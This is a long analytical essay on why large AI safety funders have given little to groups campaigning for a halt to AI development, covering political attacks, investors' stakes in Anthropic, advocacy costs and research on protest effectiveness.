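The attacks of 2026 are the best available test. Within a few days of Amodei's essay, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a dystopian ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The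 philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch effective altruism, defended it against these attacks in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), where he mentions a White House memo accusing the movement of "putting shrimp over families".

Wang's article in the *Stanford Review* criticises the donors directly, alleging a premeditated effort by effective altruists to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its main evidence is an open letter of 28 July, in which about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang links them to the donors by citing, among other things, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for Encode, and a Guidelight leader's old forum account and 2016 conference talk. These links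 show that people in a small field know and fund each other, but not that any donor planned the letter.

The main targets in Wang's account are groups with moderate demands and employees of the AI companies, while PauseAI hardly features. Coefficient came under attack even though it had kept its distance from protesters for years, which weakens the reputational argument for holding back.

The attacks also support the case for caution, because they prove that the reputational danger is real. A large grant to a protest movement would have given Wang far better material than a forum account, and officials looking for an excuse to shut out Coefficient's grantees might have used such a grant. Nobody can know how September would have gone if Coefficient had been PauseAI's main backer.

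The attacks probably weaken the argument. The donors have less goodwill to lose with an administration that already treats them as enemies, although this does not apply to members of Congress who still work with safety groups. The donors also face hostility that they could not prevent by choosing different grantees. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, attacks the movement from the left as a justification for the wealth of Silicon Valley's elite. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions accusations of cult-like behaviour.

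Donors have less to fear from public opinion. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and concern seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began. People who see a risk may not approve of protests, but a donor to PauseAI would not be defending a fringe belief. Moskovitz has already accepted some of this exposure with his own grant to PauseAI Global.

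### Nobody can measure the results

Applicants attribute this reason to funders more often than funders give it themselves. Levin came closest to stating it from inside a funder, soon after the EU agreed its AI Act in December 2023. He said Open Philanthropy was "pretty bullish" on supporting communications and advocacy but had taken a while to hire staff who could judge the opportunities. By his account, the obstacle was a shortage of expertise, which money can fix.

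Hiring would not solve a deeper problem, which is that funders of halt campaigns get almost no feedback on whether their grants work. Governments either impose a halt or they do not, so a campaign can look like a failure right up until it succeeds. If it does succeed, many groups will claim the credit. Funders of a malaria charity, by contrast, can compare infection rates before and after a grant and improve their choices over time.

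Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, accepted most of this in a series of posts in 2025 but argued that research on AI governance has the same problem. A grantmaker can count a paper's citations, but they are very weak evidence of whether the paper made a catastrophe less likely. If funders tolerate this problem in research, it cannot be their reason for avoiding advocacy. Yet he estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

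His explanation was that grantmakers fund people like themselves. He looked up the staff of the field's five largest institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 15% each, for a total equivalent to five experts. By similar rules he counted 19 researchers, nearly four for every advocacy expert.

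The ratio rests on a rough count. Green-Lowe relied on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, and chose the weights himself. He did not count policy research as relevant experience, even at a Washington think tank. The big funders had also turned down his organisation. And funders may have hired researchers because they had already decided to back research, rather than the other way round. But even after generous corrections, few of the people judging campaigns would have much campaigning experience.

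Funders had begun to respond. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund the Center, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. Coefficient recently went further by choosing Caleb Watney to lead its Washington work. Green-Lowe's complaint is probably less accurate for the end of 2026 than for 2025.

He also wanted funders to write down what they were looking for. In an earlier job, he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing the housing it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants could work out from their own performance whether they would keep their funding. He thought AI funders should be free to depart from such scores but should explain in writing when they did, so that a grantmaker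 who simply disliked protests would have to notice it. He showed drafts to all five funders, and several corrected his facts, but none gave an explanation that satisfied him.

Success is easier to score in housing than in politics. The Center could report 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and three cases in which an office accepted its edits to a draft bill, but its former employee wrote that nobody really knew whether it had made a difference. A group seeking a halt could also count protests and phone calls to legislators, and under a bad rubric it would score well just for being active.

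Funders can still make rough estimates. Green-Lowe said that a major donor had tried to estimate how much good his proposed laws would do if they passed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders make similar estimates in every round, and they backed PauseAI Global although nobody can measure its effect on the chance of a halt. Poor measurement is a reason to start small and ask for regular reports, but not to treat halt groups differently from the governance researchers whom the same funders support.

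### The objection is to the organisation, not the aim

Levin gave the clearest example of this from inside a funder, again around the end of 2023. He was not sure what to think of Elmore's work and PauseAI. He liked a protest at which activists gave Meta's employees copies of a research paper on open-source AI, and he thought spreading awareness of catastrophic risk was very valuable. But he worried that the activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. He was also unsure whether calling for a pause would help, because it might put off the experts policymakers defer to.

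He also criticised ControlAI's campaign against responsible scaling policies. He believed the policies were insufficient and that ControlAI should have said so, but he thought that calling them a harmful pretence of safety risked discouraging companies from adopting any. He considered ControlAI's proposal for an international AI institution important and worth developing.

Marcus Abramovitch, a contributor to the forum, was much harsher about PauseAI in 2024. He described its protests as juvenile stunts that made the whole safety movement look unserious, and said that its members called Sam Altman and Amodei evil. Another contributor pointed out that the video he cited did not show this. Abramovitch conceded that he might have misremembered, and that the protesters had chanted that the companies "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were reckless. Ben West, a third participant, found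 this tame for a protest. (Amodei himself now writes that building AI too fast is reckless.)

West also suspected that Abramovitch did not want PauseAI to succeed, and that no change of tactics would have won him over. Abramovitch replied that he was uncertain whether pausing AI was a good idea, and wished PauseAI were less certain too. His first objection had been that a pause was the wrong policy, because other regulations would slow AI down and bring further benefits. Criticism of a group's manners is easier to voice than opposition to its goal, and a critic who holds both views may not know which is his real reason.

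Sometimes funders have good reason to doubt the organisation itself. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy concluded, after talking to people who knew the funders, that the Center's own mistakes had mattered more than the employee first believed. It had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding members to disagreements over direction. When the Center appealed to the public for money, one commenter warned that funders often know damaging things about a group that they have strong reasons not to publish, so small donors should be cautious about a group that every major funder has declined. This is sensible advice for donors, but the group cannot answer criticisms that nobody will share with it.

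A funder's record across several groups is more informative than any single refusal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported MIRI in 2025 and PauseAI Global in 2026, and gave other halt groups little or nothing. This is roughly what one would expect if its evaluators accept the aim but differ about the organisations. Coefficient has no known grant to any group that was asking for a halt when it received the money. Groups asking for a halt range from MIRI's policy staff to ControlAI's lobbyists and PauseAI's volunteers. Dislike of tactics could explain the absence of a grant to one of them, but is unlikely to explain it for all of them unless most never applied.

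A funder that wanted a halt campaign but disliked the existing ones could also help start another. Coefficient already looks for founders of new safety organisations through Project Tailwind, but it is not known to have sought one to start a halt campaign. It could clear up much of the uncertainty by describing a halt group it would fund.

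## Do funders' stakes in AI companies affect what they support?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and some other halt advocates have a simpler explanation for funders' caution than the funders' staff give. They think people who own shares in AI companies, or are close to those who run them, will not pay to stop those companies. This is not always true, since two early Anthropic investors funded PauseAI Global's grant of about $1.5 million in 2026. A milder claim, that such donors give halt groups less than they would without the shares, is plausible but much harder to test. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum made this milder claim, writing that investments "could be a factor" in the shortage of money for slowing AI down, and urged people to sell their shares and give to PauseAI instead.

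### The investments and personal ties

Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind when it was a start-up, and in 2021 he joined Anthropic's first funding round. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so his original shares no longer give him a direct interest in its success. He is not known to have sold his Anthropic shares.

Dustin Moskovitz took part in the same Anthropic round. A critic of the investment wrote on LessWrong that Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had advised him to make it. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited in Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The couple have not named the nonprofit. If they still influence its spending, a rise in Anthropic's share price gives them more to donate, though it no longer makes them richer.

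Open Philanthropy's first large tie was to OpenAI. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit laboratory when Open Philanthropy gave it a $30 million grant in 2017. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI but no shares in it.

Karnofsky's connection to Anthropic is closer. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president, and by February 2025 he was working there. He therefore no longer helps choose Coefficient's grants, though he worked for years with people who still do.

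### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn has answered a related criticism, that someone who fears AI should not invest in it. In comments on LessWrong, he described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had behaved similarly. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have raised it from venture capitalists if he had not invested. He added that his giving rises with his wealth and is needed more if AI moves fast.

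The last two reasons together amount to a hedge. Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares would turn it into $500 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. Ordinary shares would turn it into $275 million either way, the same average return. If a dollar of safety work does three units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case, the AI shares produce 775 million units on average and the ordinary shares 550 million. The AI shares do about 40% more good because they give the donor more money when each dollar does more good.

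The hedge only works if the donor can sell the shares before the danger arrives. Tallinn admitted that he often could not, and that his policy "does not work too well" if very little time is left. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should help, although most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell.

A different objection to his first reason is that if every investor who worries about AI assumes someone else would have supplied the money, they all invest, and together they help to start a company that some of them wish did not exist. Tallinn accepted this as fair criticism if one judges an investment as a policy that many similar people follow. He also acknowledged that investors known to care about safety might have helped Anthropic to recruit its first staff. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, had turned down the chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval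 of Anthropic's plans and feared that owning shares would bias him in its favour. Tallinn said that concern about signalling had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI at about that time. A world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

These are all reasons for buying the shares, whereas Elmore objects to how owning them affects a donor's judgment. A donor can have good reasons to buy shares and still be biased by owning them, as Dai expected to be.

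The reply that addresses her complaint is that Tallinn has other people choose the grants. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called it well known that he does this because of his conflict of interest, but suspected that those people favour the industry more than they realise. Tallinn also keeps some control, since he decides how much money to entrust to each of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders. But the 2025 panel included MIRI's president and its chief executive, who were then campaigning for a halt, and a donor who wanted to protect his Anthropic shares would have had good reason to exclude them.

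### How much would a halt cost the donors?

A successful halt would almost certainly make AI investors poorer. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026). Much of that value must come from profits that investors expect from systems that nobody has built yet and that a halt could forbid. The shares would still be worth something, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and save what it now spends on training larger ones, and its competitors would have to stop too.

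The more AI shares a donor owns, the stronger the motive. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a $1.5 million campaign raises the chance of a halt by a tenth of a percentage point, and that a halt would cut the value of AI shares by 80%. A donor with $1 billion in AI shares would lose $800 million in a halt, so the campaign would cost that donor an average of $800,000 on top of the grant, or about half the size of the grant. Anthropic's seven founders together own shares worth about $140 billion at the listing price, so the same campaign would cost them a combined $112 million on average.

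An outside investor has a moderate financial reason to avoid funding groups that advocate a halt, and a founder has a huge one. Both calculations leave out the catastrophe that a halt is meant to prevent. An investor who fully accepted the pessimists' view would have a selfish reason to fund a halt, because their shares would be worthless to them if they died. The financial motive is therefore strongest for people who already think the danger is small or the campaign is hopeless.

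The effect of owning shares is hard to isolate because one belief can explain both a donor's investments and their funding decisions. Someone who believes that a careful company at the front of the field is the best available protection against the dangers of AI may buy Anthropic shares and also decline to fund protests against the company, without the shares influencing that decision. But a donor who has owned shares in a company for several years, and has friends who work there, may also find the arguments for that company more convincing than they are.

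### Does the motive show in the grants?

An unbiased funder might do most of what a funder biased by a stake in AI companies would do. Both could support AI safety research, tests of dangerous capabilities and moderate regulation. An unbiased funder would also give little to groups advocating a halt if it thought a halt very unlikely. But only a biased funder should change its grants when its stake changes and the case for the grants does not.

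Moskovitz's case comes closest to such a test, and the dates are consistent with the accusation. He bought the shares in 2021, is not known to have funded any group campaigning for a halt while he owned them, gave up the profits in 2025 and appeared as a donor to PauseAI Global in 2026. But over the same period AI became much more alarming, and he left his job at Asana and started giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders may have chosen the grant.

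Tallinn's record, by contrast, suggests that a stake in an AI company need not stop a funder from supporting a halt. He is not known to have given up his Anthropic shares, and he paid about twice as much of the PauseAI Global grant as Moskovitz did. The fund he mostly finances had also recommended up to $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025, when MIRI was already campaigning for a halt. In March 2023, two years after he invested in Anthropic, he signed the open letter calling for a pause. The letter also asked for government action that could have bound Anthropic, although a cynic could argue that the pause itself, set at the level of GPT-4, would have hurt Anthropic less than OpenAI, which was ahead at the time.

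The example of the Future of Life Institute also counts against the accusation. If Tallinn is right that its investment policy has resembled his own, one of the best-known organizations campaigning against superintelligence has been willing to profit from AI companies.

If AI shares were the main obstacle to funding halt groups, donors without such shares should have funded them. None is known to have done so on a large scale before 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund has no known grants to halt groups, Manifund's regrantors seem to have shown little interest, and the public has given small amounts. But the Long-Term Future Fund has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, and nobody has published what individual regrantors own, which weakens this evidence. Still, other reasons, such as doubts about whether protests work, must explain much of the caution.

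Loyalty to Anthropic in particular explains even less about what funders support. Stop AI's best-known protests have targeted OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. An investor who cared only about Anthropic's position might have wanted to fund them, although the permanent ban Stop AI demands would ruin Anthropic too. Stop AI has no known grants from Tallinn or Moskovitz.

Karnofsky's case is harder to judge. In a 2023 essay, he favored responsible scaling policies, which suited Anthropic, since it had published one a month earlier. But he also supported a global pause in principle in that essay, which he could easily have left out if he were set on protecting his family's shares. His marriage may have affected him without his knowing, such as by making him more confident that companies would keep their promises, but outsiders can't measure this and he probably can't either.

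The 2026 grant shows that Anthropic's investors do not uniformly refuse to fund halt campaigns. It is weaker evidence about whether their stakes affect how much they give. PauseAI Global could not threaten anyone's fortune with $1.5 million, and a biased donor might support a small protest group while refusing the $50 million a year that ControlAI wants. An unbiased donor might also refuse that request, because ControlAI has never managed a budget that large.

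The absence of earlier grants is also only limited evidence that investors' stakes influenced their giving. PauseAI Global started in 2023 and MIRI changed direction in 2024, so investors had only two or three years to fund groups advocating a halt, and Tallinn's fund did support MIRI during that time. The absence is stronger evidence in Moskovitz's case, because his advisers had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on AI safety over those years.

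The Survival and Flourishing Fund could run a much better test because its recommenders all evaluate the same applicants in the same round. If they declared their shares in AI companies, the fund could check whether recommenders with large holdings gave lower values than those with none to groups that advocate a halt. Recommenders' beliefs could still explain some of any difference.

### Donors whose money comes from AI

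Tallinn and Moskovitz both made their first fortunes outside AI, but many of the next large donors will have made nearly all their money from a single AI company.

In an interview published in early September 2026, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. He was relying on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion. Berger compared the increase to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of all American giving.

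The 10% payout rate is optimistic. American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% a year, which would halve the projected giving. Many lab employees use donor-advised funds, which give the tax deduction immediately and have no minimum yearly payout. The projection also covers giving to every cause. If AI safety received 1% of $40 billion, it would get $400 million a year, more than Coefficient gave to the field in 2025.

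Anthropic has since gone public, and its shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. The table uses Canelakes's figures to show what its charitable commitments were worth at that price and what they would be worth if the shares fell 80%.

| Source | At $87.64 a share | After an 80% fall | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | $15bn | The company has transferred the shares but set no timetable for grants |
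| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching shares | $70bn | $14bn | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118bn | $24bn | Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable" |

The founders' pledge has grown very fast. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued it at $37.8 billion before the listing, already nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth. The OpenAI Foundation is even more exposed because its main asset is about a quarter of OpenAI.

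One forum contributor predicted that donations from Anthropic's founders and staff would have a strong pro-Anthropic bias. They have a greater financial interest than Tallinn ever had, and most of their friends probably work in the industry. The company's political spending is consistent with a preference for regulation over a halt. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than 12 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for groups that advocate a halt since 2023.

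AI company staff do not all agree, however. The employees who signed the July letter asked for less than a halt, but some of them may want one. A group advocating a halt would not need many such donors. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its share donation programme, and together they have pledged about $23 billion, or nearly $9 million each on average. That average pledge is enough to fund PauseAI Global's 2026 grant five times over. Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one that its longer-serving employees pledge, so if the programme's rules let donors choose the recipient, the company could provide most of the money for a campaign to halt its own work.

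A donor who works for an AI company might well want to stay anonymous, and PauseAI UK's director listed such employment as one reason for anonymity. Known gifts from AI workers have mostly gone to other causes. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a collective gift, prompted by a podcast, to help animals on factory farms. Pollard also found that charities working on global health and wild animal welfare were preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff.

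The new money gives Coefficient a conflict of interest that moving Moskovitz's shares cannot remove. Smith called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which Coefficient staff wrote to attract recruits, mentions dozens of other AI safety funders that the staff advise, some able to give billions. A grantmaker hoping to advise Anthropic's founders has a reason to avoid funding protests outside their offices, whether or not it owns any shares. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. No donor is known to have objected to a grant for advocating a halt, but Coefficient's staff could guess without being told that some might.

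### What would a crash do?

Chen wrote questions about a crash for a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026, and about five people with relevant knowledge commented on them. One thought the probability of an 80% fall in the leading companies' value within two years was "not that low", and mentioned that Claude, Anthropic's model, had put it at 10%. Another wondered whether a crash would matter much, since money for AI safety might be worth less in a world where one had happened.

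How much a fall in the shares would matter depends on its cause. If they fell because AI had stopped improving, there would be less money for safety work but also less danger. But Chen also imagined a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. AI development would then continue while many of the people paying for safety work lost their fortunes.

An earlier, smaller example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who supported several efforts to reduce the risk from AI until the exchange collapsed in 2022. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune reported that FTX's administrators sold the stake for $884 million and that the money went towards repaying customers. The investment made a profit, but none of it went to AI safety because FTX had failed for other reasons.

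A halt would probably cause AI share prices to crash. Pessimists want a halt partly to give alignment researchers more time, but those researchers would need salaries for years, perhaps decades, and the donors most interested in paying them would have just lost much of their wealth. Governments that had agreed to the halt might cover some of the cost. Donors could also sell some of their AI shares in advance, although most people who held Anthropic shares before the listing cannot do so until the spring of 2027.

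## What do halt groups achieve with the money they get?

Halt groups have briefed hundreds of lawmakers and gathered thousands of supporters on small budgets. Nearly all of these counts come from the groups themselves, and nobody has shown that the work has made a halt more likely.

### Budgets and results

The figures below for PauseAI Global come from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising appeal by da Rui and Fournes. Holly Elmore gave the budget for PauseAI US in her own fundraising appeal. The Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), a review by Ishual, who runs ControlAI's work in Canada.

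| Group | Spending | Paid staff | Results | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Under $600,000 since 2023 | A small executive team and several country organisers | Groups in more than 15 countries; about 200 volunteer applications a month | PauseAI Global |
| PauseAI US | About $440,000 a year | Three | Letter-writing campaigns; volunteers' meetings with congressional offices | PauseAI US |
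| ControlAI in Canada | Unclear | One | Over 135 lawmakers briefed; over 40 public supporters | The staff member himself |
| MIRI's advocacy | Unclear | Communications and policy teams | A bestselling book; talks with US officials | The New York Times, for the book |

PauseAI Global held its most visible events in February 2026. Eight members of the European Parliament attended its conference in Brussels, and about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI calls the march the largest AI safety protest so far. PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. But it organised the London march with groups that campaign against AI's present harms, so some of the marchers may not have come to demand a pause.

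PauseAI's national chapters did much of the work with lawmakers. The German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its statement supporting red lines for AI. In Britain, 60 policymakers signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, after the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the British government's AI institute access. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. This is the nearest thing in PauseAI's record to a change in a company's behaviour, though Google may have had other reasons for giving access.

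Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge the limits of this record. Chapters planned most of the early 2026 events before the current leadership took over in December 2025, so the events are little evidence of how well the new organisation works. PauseAI also could not track how many people took part in its campaigns until it adopted Activoice, a tool for emailing representatives. Its first federation-wide campaign produced "thousands" of emails in 14 countries.

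PauseAI US has a full-time lobbyist and asks volunteers to write to Congress. In May 2025 it campaigned against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1, but many larger organisations had also opposed it, so PauseAI US can claim only a small part of the credit. MIRI's clearest success with the public is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's cost is hard to estimate because MIRI also pays for policy research and hosts unrelated projects.

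### What does a briefing cost?

The cost of ControlAI's Canadian work is the easiest to estimate because one person did it. Between July 2025 and late November 2026, he gave over 200 briefings. He met 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of Canada's parliament, for at least half an hour each.

If he costs ControlAI $150,000 a year, including travel and support from colleagues, seventeen months would cost about $212,000, or roughly $1,100 per briefing, $1,600 per lawmaker briefed and $5,300 per public supporter. The $150,000 is a guess, but even twice these amounts would be small for a funder that spends hundreds of millions a year.

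PauseAI Global's figures give only an upper limit on what each of the 60 British signatures cost. The limit is $10,000, which assumes the group's whole $600,000 went on winning them. The money also paid for everything else the group did, and some chapters raise their own funds. Counting unpaid work would raise the estimate. Maxime Fournes, now the chief executive, worked full-time for two years without pay, and at $60,000 a year his labour alone would have added a fifth to the group's costs.

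ControlAI is not necessarily twice as efficient, because a Canadian parliamentarian who backs a campaign statement has done something different from a British policymaker who signs a letter about one company's testing. Some supporters would have agreed without a briefing, and the most sympathetic lawmakers probably accept meetings first, so the next 40 supporters may cost more than the first 40.

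The gap between winning supporters and getting a halt is bigger. An earlier section used the example of a $1.5 million campaign that raises the chance of a halt by a tenth of a percentage point. At $5,300 each, that budget would be enough to win about 280 parliamentary supporters, so each would have to raise the chance by about one in 280,000. A funder couldn't tell from ControlAI's counts whether the true figure is ten times higher or zero. Canadian supporters matter mainly if their government helps bring about a treaty.

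Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a treaty:

- a public mandate that makes signing politically rewarding
- agreement among experts and other elites that a pause is the responsible course
- political will in several major powers
- a technical plan that is ready to carry out
- an organisation able to turn a sudden crisis into political action

They think PauseAI can help with the first, third and fifth. Most of what PauseAI counts relates to the first, and the fifth is almost impossible to observe before a crisis. PauseAI has used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and the evidence that it worked is that many volunteers found the broadcast useful.

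Counts of outputs also leave out any harm a group does. In the comments on PauseAI Global's appeal, Dave Kasten complained that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him and other safety workers personally on social media, and said he would not give any of his own money to PauseAI US while she was there. Alvaro Cuba, its development director, defended confronting people who join AI companies. A prospective donor who read Elmore's posts found much of what she wrote appealing. Whoever is right, a funder who counted only meetings would miss the dispute, which could also affect PauseAI Global because few outsiders know that the two groups are separate.

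### The groups' own case for more money

Gates (2026) collected descriptions of the grassroots organisations in late November for *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. The organisations wrote most of the entries themselves, and Gates warns that nobody has independently verified their claims. The roundup is useful for learning which groups exist and what they want, but it does not evaluate them.

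Gates argues that grassroots work and media advocacy are arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety "given its urgency and potential". There is probably little time left to slow AI down, and moving money and turning it into results both take time, so a grant made within weeks is worth more than one made within months. Gates also thinks that years of scarce funding have made some groups too timid to act when they could achieve something ambitious.

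Gates founded Humans in Control and describes many of these views as lightly held. The claim about scarcity is plausible, and it makes the evidence harder to interpret because a poor record may partly reflect a lack of money. But a funder cannot excuse every poor record this way. It is easy to show that grassroots groups receive a tiny share of the field's money, but whether they are the most underfunded also depends on whether an extra dollar would do more there than elsewhere, which is disputed.

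The groups' plans are more concrete. PauseAI Global has published three budgets:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two training conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Directors of operations, policy and fundraising; two more regional organisers; new chapters, especially in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers; senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU; a content team; paid advertising; about ten times as much money for chapters |

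Elmore's goal for 2026 was $1 million, so that she would have a reserve and enough security to hire more people. ControlAI's $50 million plan is 50 times that size.

### How one donor compared them

The most detailed independent comparison comes from Michael Dickens, an individual donor who publishes his reasoning. In November 2024 he reviewed 28 organisations that work on AI policy, spending an hour or two on each and stopping as soon as he found a reason not to give. He looked for groups that tried to persuade policymakers, concentrated on extinction risk, worked on American policy and were short of money. He also checked whether their reports proposed anything specific. He generally avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he distrusted its judgment on AI policy.

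Before comparing groups, Dickens had to decide whether to fund policy at all. He built a rough model in which a donation to alignment research matters only if it takes total spending past the amount needed to solve the problem, just as a vote matters only if it breaks a tie. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. If he were sure of those numbers, a donation would be almost worthless, but he was very unsure of them, so there was a real chance that the two amounts would be close.

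Using Dickens's own inputs, his model estimated that policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. More pessimistic inputs pushed the ratio above 1,000, and it fell below one if there was a nearly 50% chance of solving alignment without government help. Dickens admitted that he had chosen policy before building the model and would have adjusted the model if its results had contradicted that choice. The model therefore shows which assumption matters most but adds little independent support for his choice.

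Dickens's top five groups in 2024 were the AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and MIRI. He ranked the AI Safety and Governance Fund, a very small group that tests which messages about AI risk persuade people, first largely because it was cheap. He planned to give the fund $5,000 and PauseAI US $30,000, and had already given PauseAI Global $5,000. With more money, he would also have funded other groups, including ControlAI. He ruled out Stop AI, whose founders, he thought, kept changing their explanation of why they blocked traffic.

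A year later he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. By then he thought its letter-writing campaigns might be its most important work, because he knew of no other group running them. ControlAI had become his tentative favourite among the 501(c)(4) groups. He counted the lack of visible results from pause protests as weak evidence against them. He did not expect the campaign for a pause to succeed, but he thought every other plan was worse.

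Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to the 2024 review. He suspected that the outcome might depend on how much of their computing power AI companies devoted to alignment at the critical moment. If campaigning led executives to associate safety with their companies' enemies, they might devote less, and several good laws might not make up for the loss. He suggested backing activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it loses. Dickens replied that Alexander had made him less certain, though he thought the argument depended on alignment being fairly easy and executives being open to persuasion.

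Dickens's conclusions depend heavily on his starting assumptions. A donor who thought alignment was likely to succeed, or who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment, could follow the same steps and end up with a completely different list. His method also favours groups that explain themselves well in public, which he acknowledged was unfair to groups that spend their time on other things.

### Does protest work?

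In April 2025, Dickens reviewed the research on protest and found it better than he had expected. He became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help, but the good evidence was about nationwide protests, and he found none on small ones. The results for disruptive protests were mixed.

The effect of protests is hard to measure, mainly because people protest more where opinion is already moving their way. In 2013 the economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues got around this by studying the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with places that were just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home whatever the local political mood, so later differences between these places probably come from attendance. Republicans gained more votes in the 2010 elections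 where it had stayed dry, at a rate of well over one extra vote for each extra protester. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively.

In a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Again using rainfall, he estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. This evidence supports PauseAI's strict rule against violence.

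Researchers know less about the effects of nonviolent disruption. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway, and Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from about 50% to 53%. That fits the radical flank effect, but everyone surveyed was exposed to the same news that week, so there was no comparison group to show whether the protest caused the rise.

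Halt groups also ask supporters to contact their representatives. To test whether constituents' calls work, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get calls about an anti-bullying bill. Their results, published in 2015, suggest that the calls raised the probability of a legislator supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. Calls to Congress about AI may have less effect, because an anti-bullying bill has few rich opponents and a member of Congress gets far more calls than a state legislator.

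Effects of this size may not carry over to halt advocacy, for several reasons. The Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, compared with 300 at the London march. The rainfall studies measured votes for a party, and the Tea Party had one ready to take up its demands. No major party in the United States or Britain campaigns for a halt, so voters convinced by a protest may have nobody to vote for. Researchers also tend to study movements that became famous, which makes protest look more effective than it usually is. Finally, a domestic law needs only one legislature, while a treaty needs several governments, including that of China, where PauseAI has no chapter.

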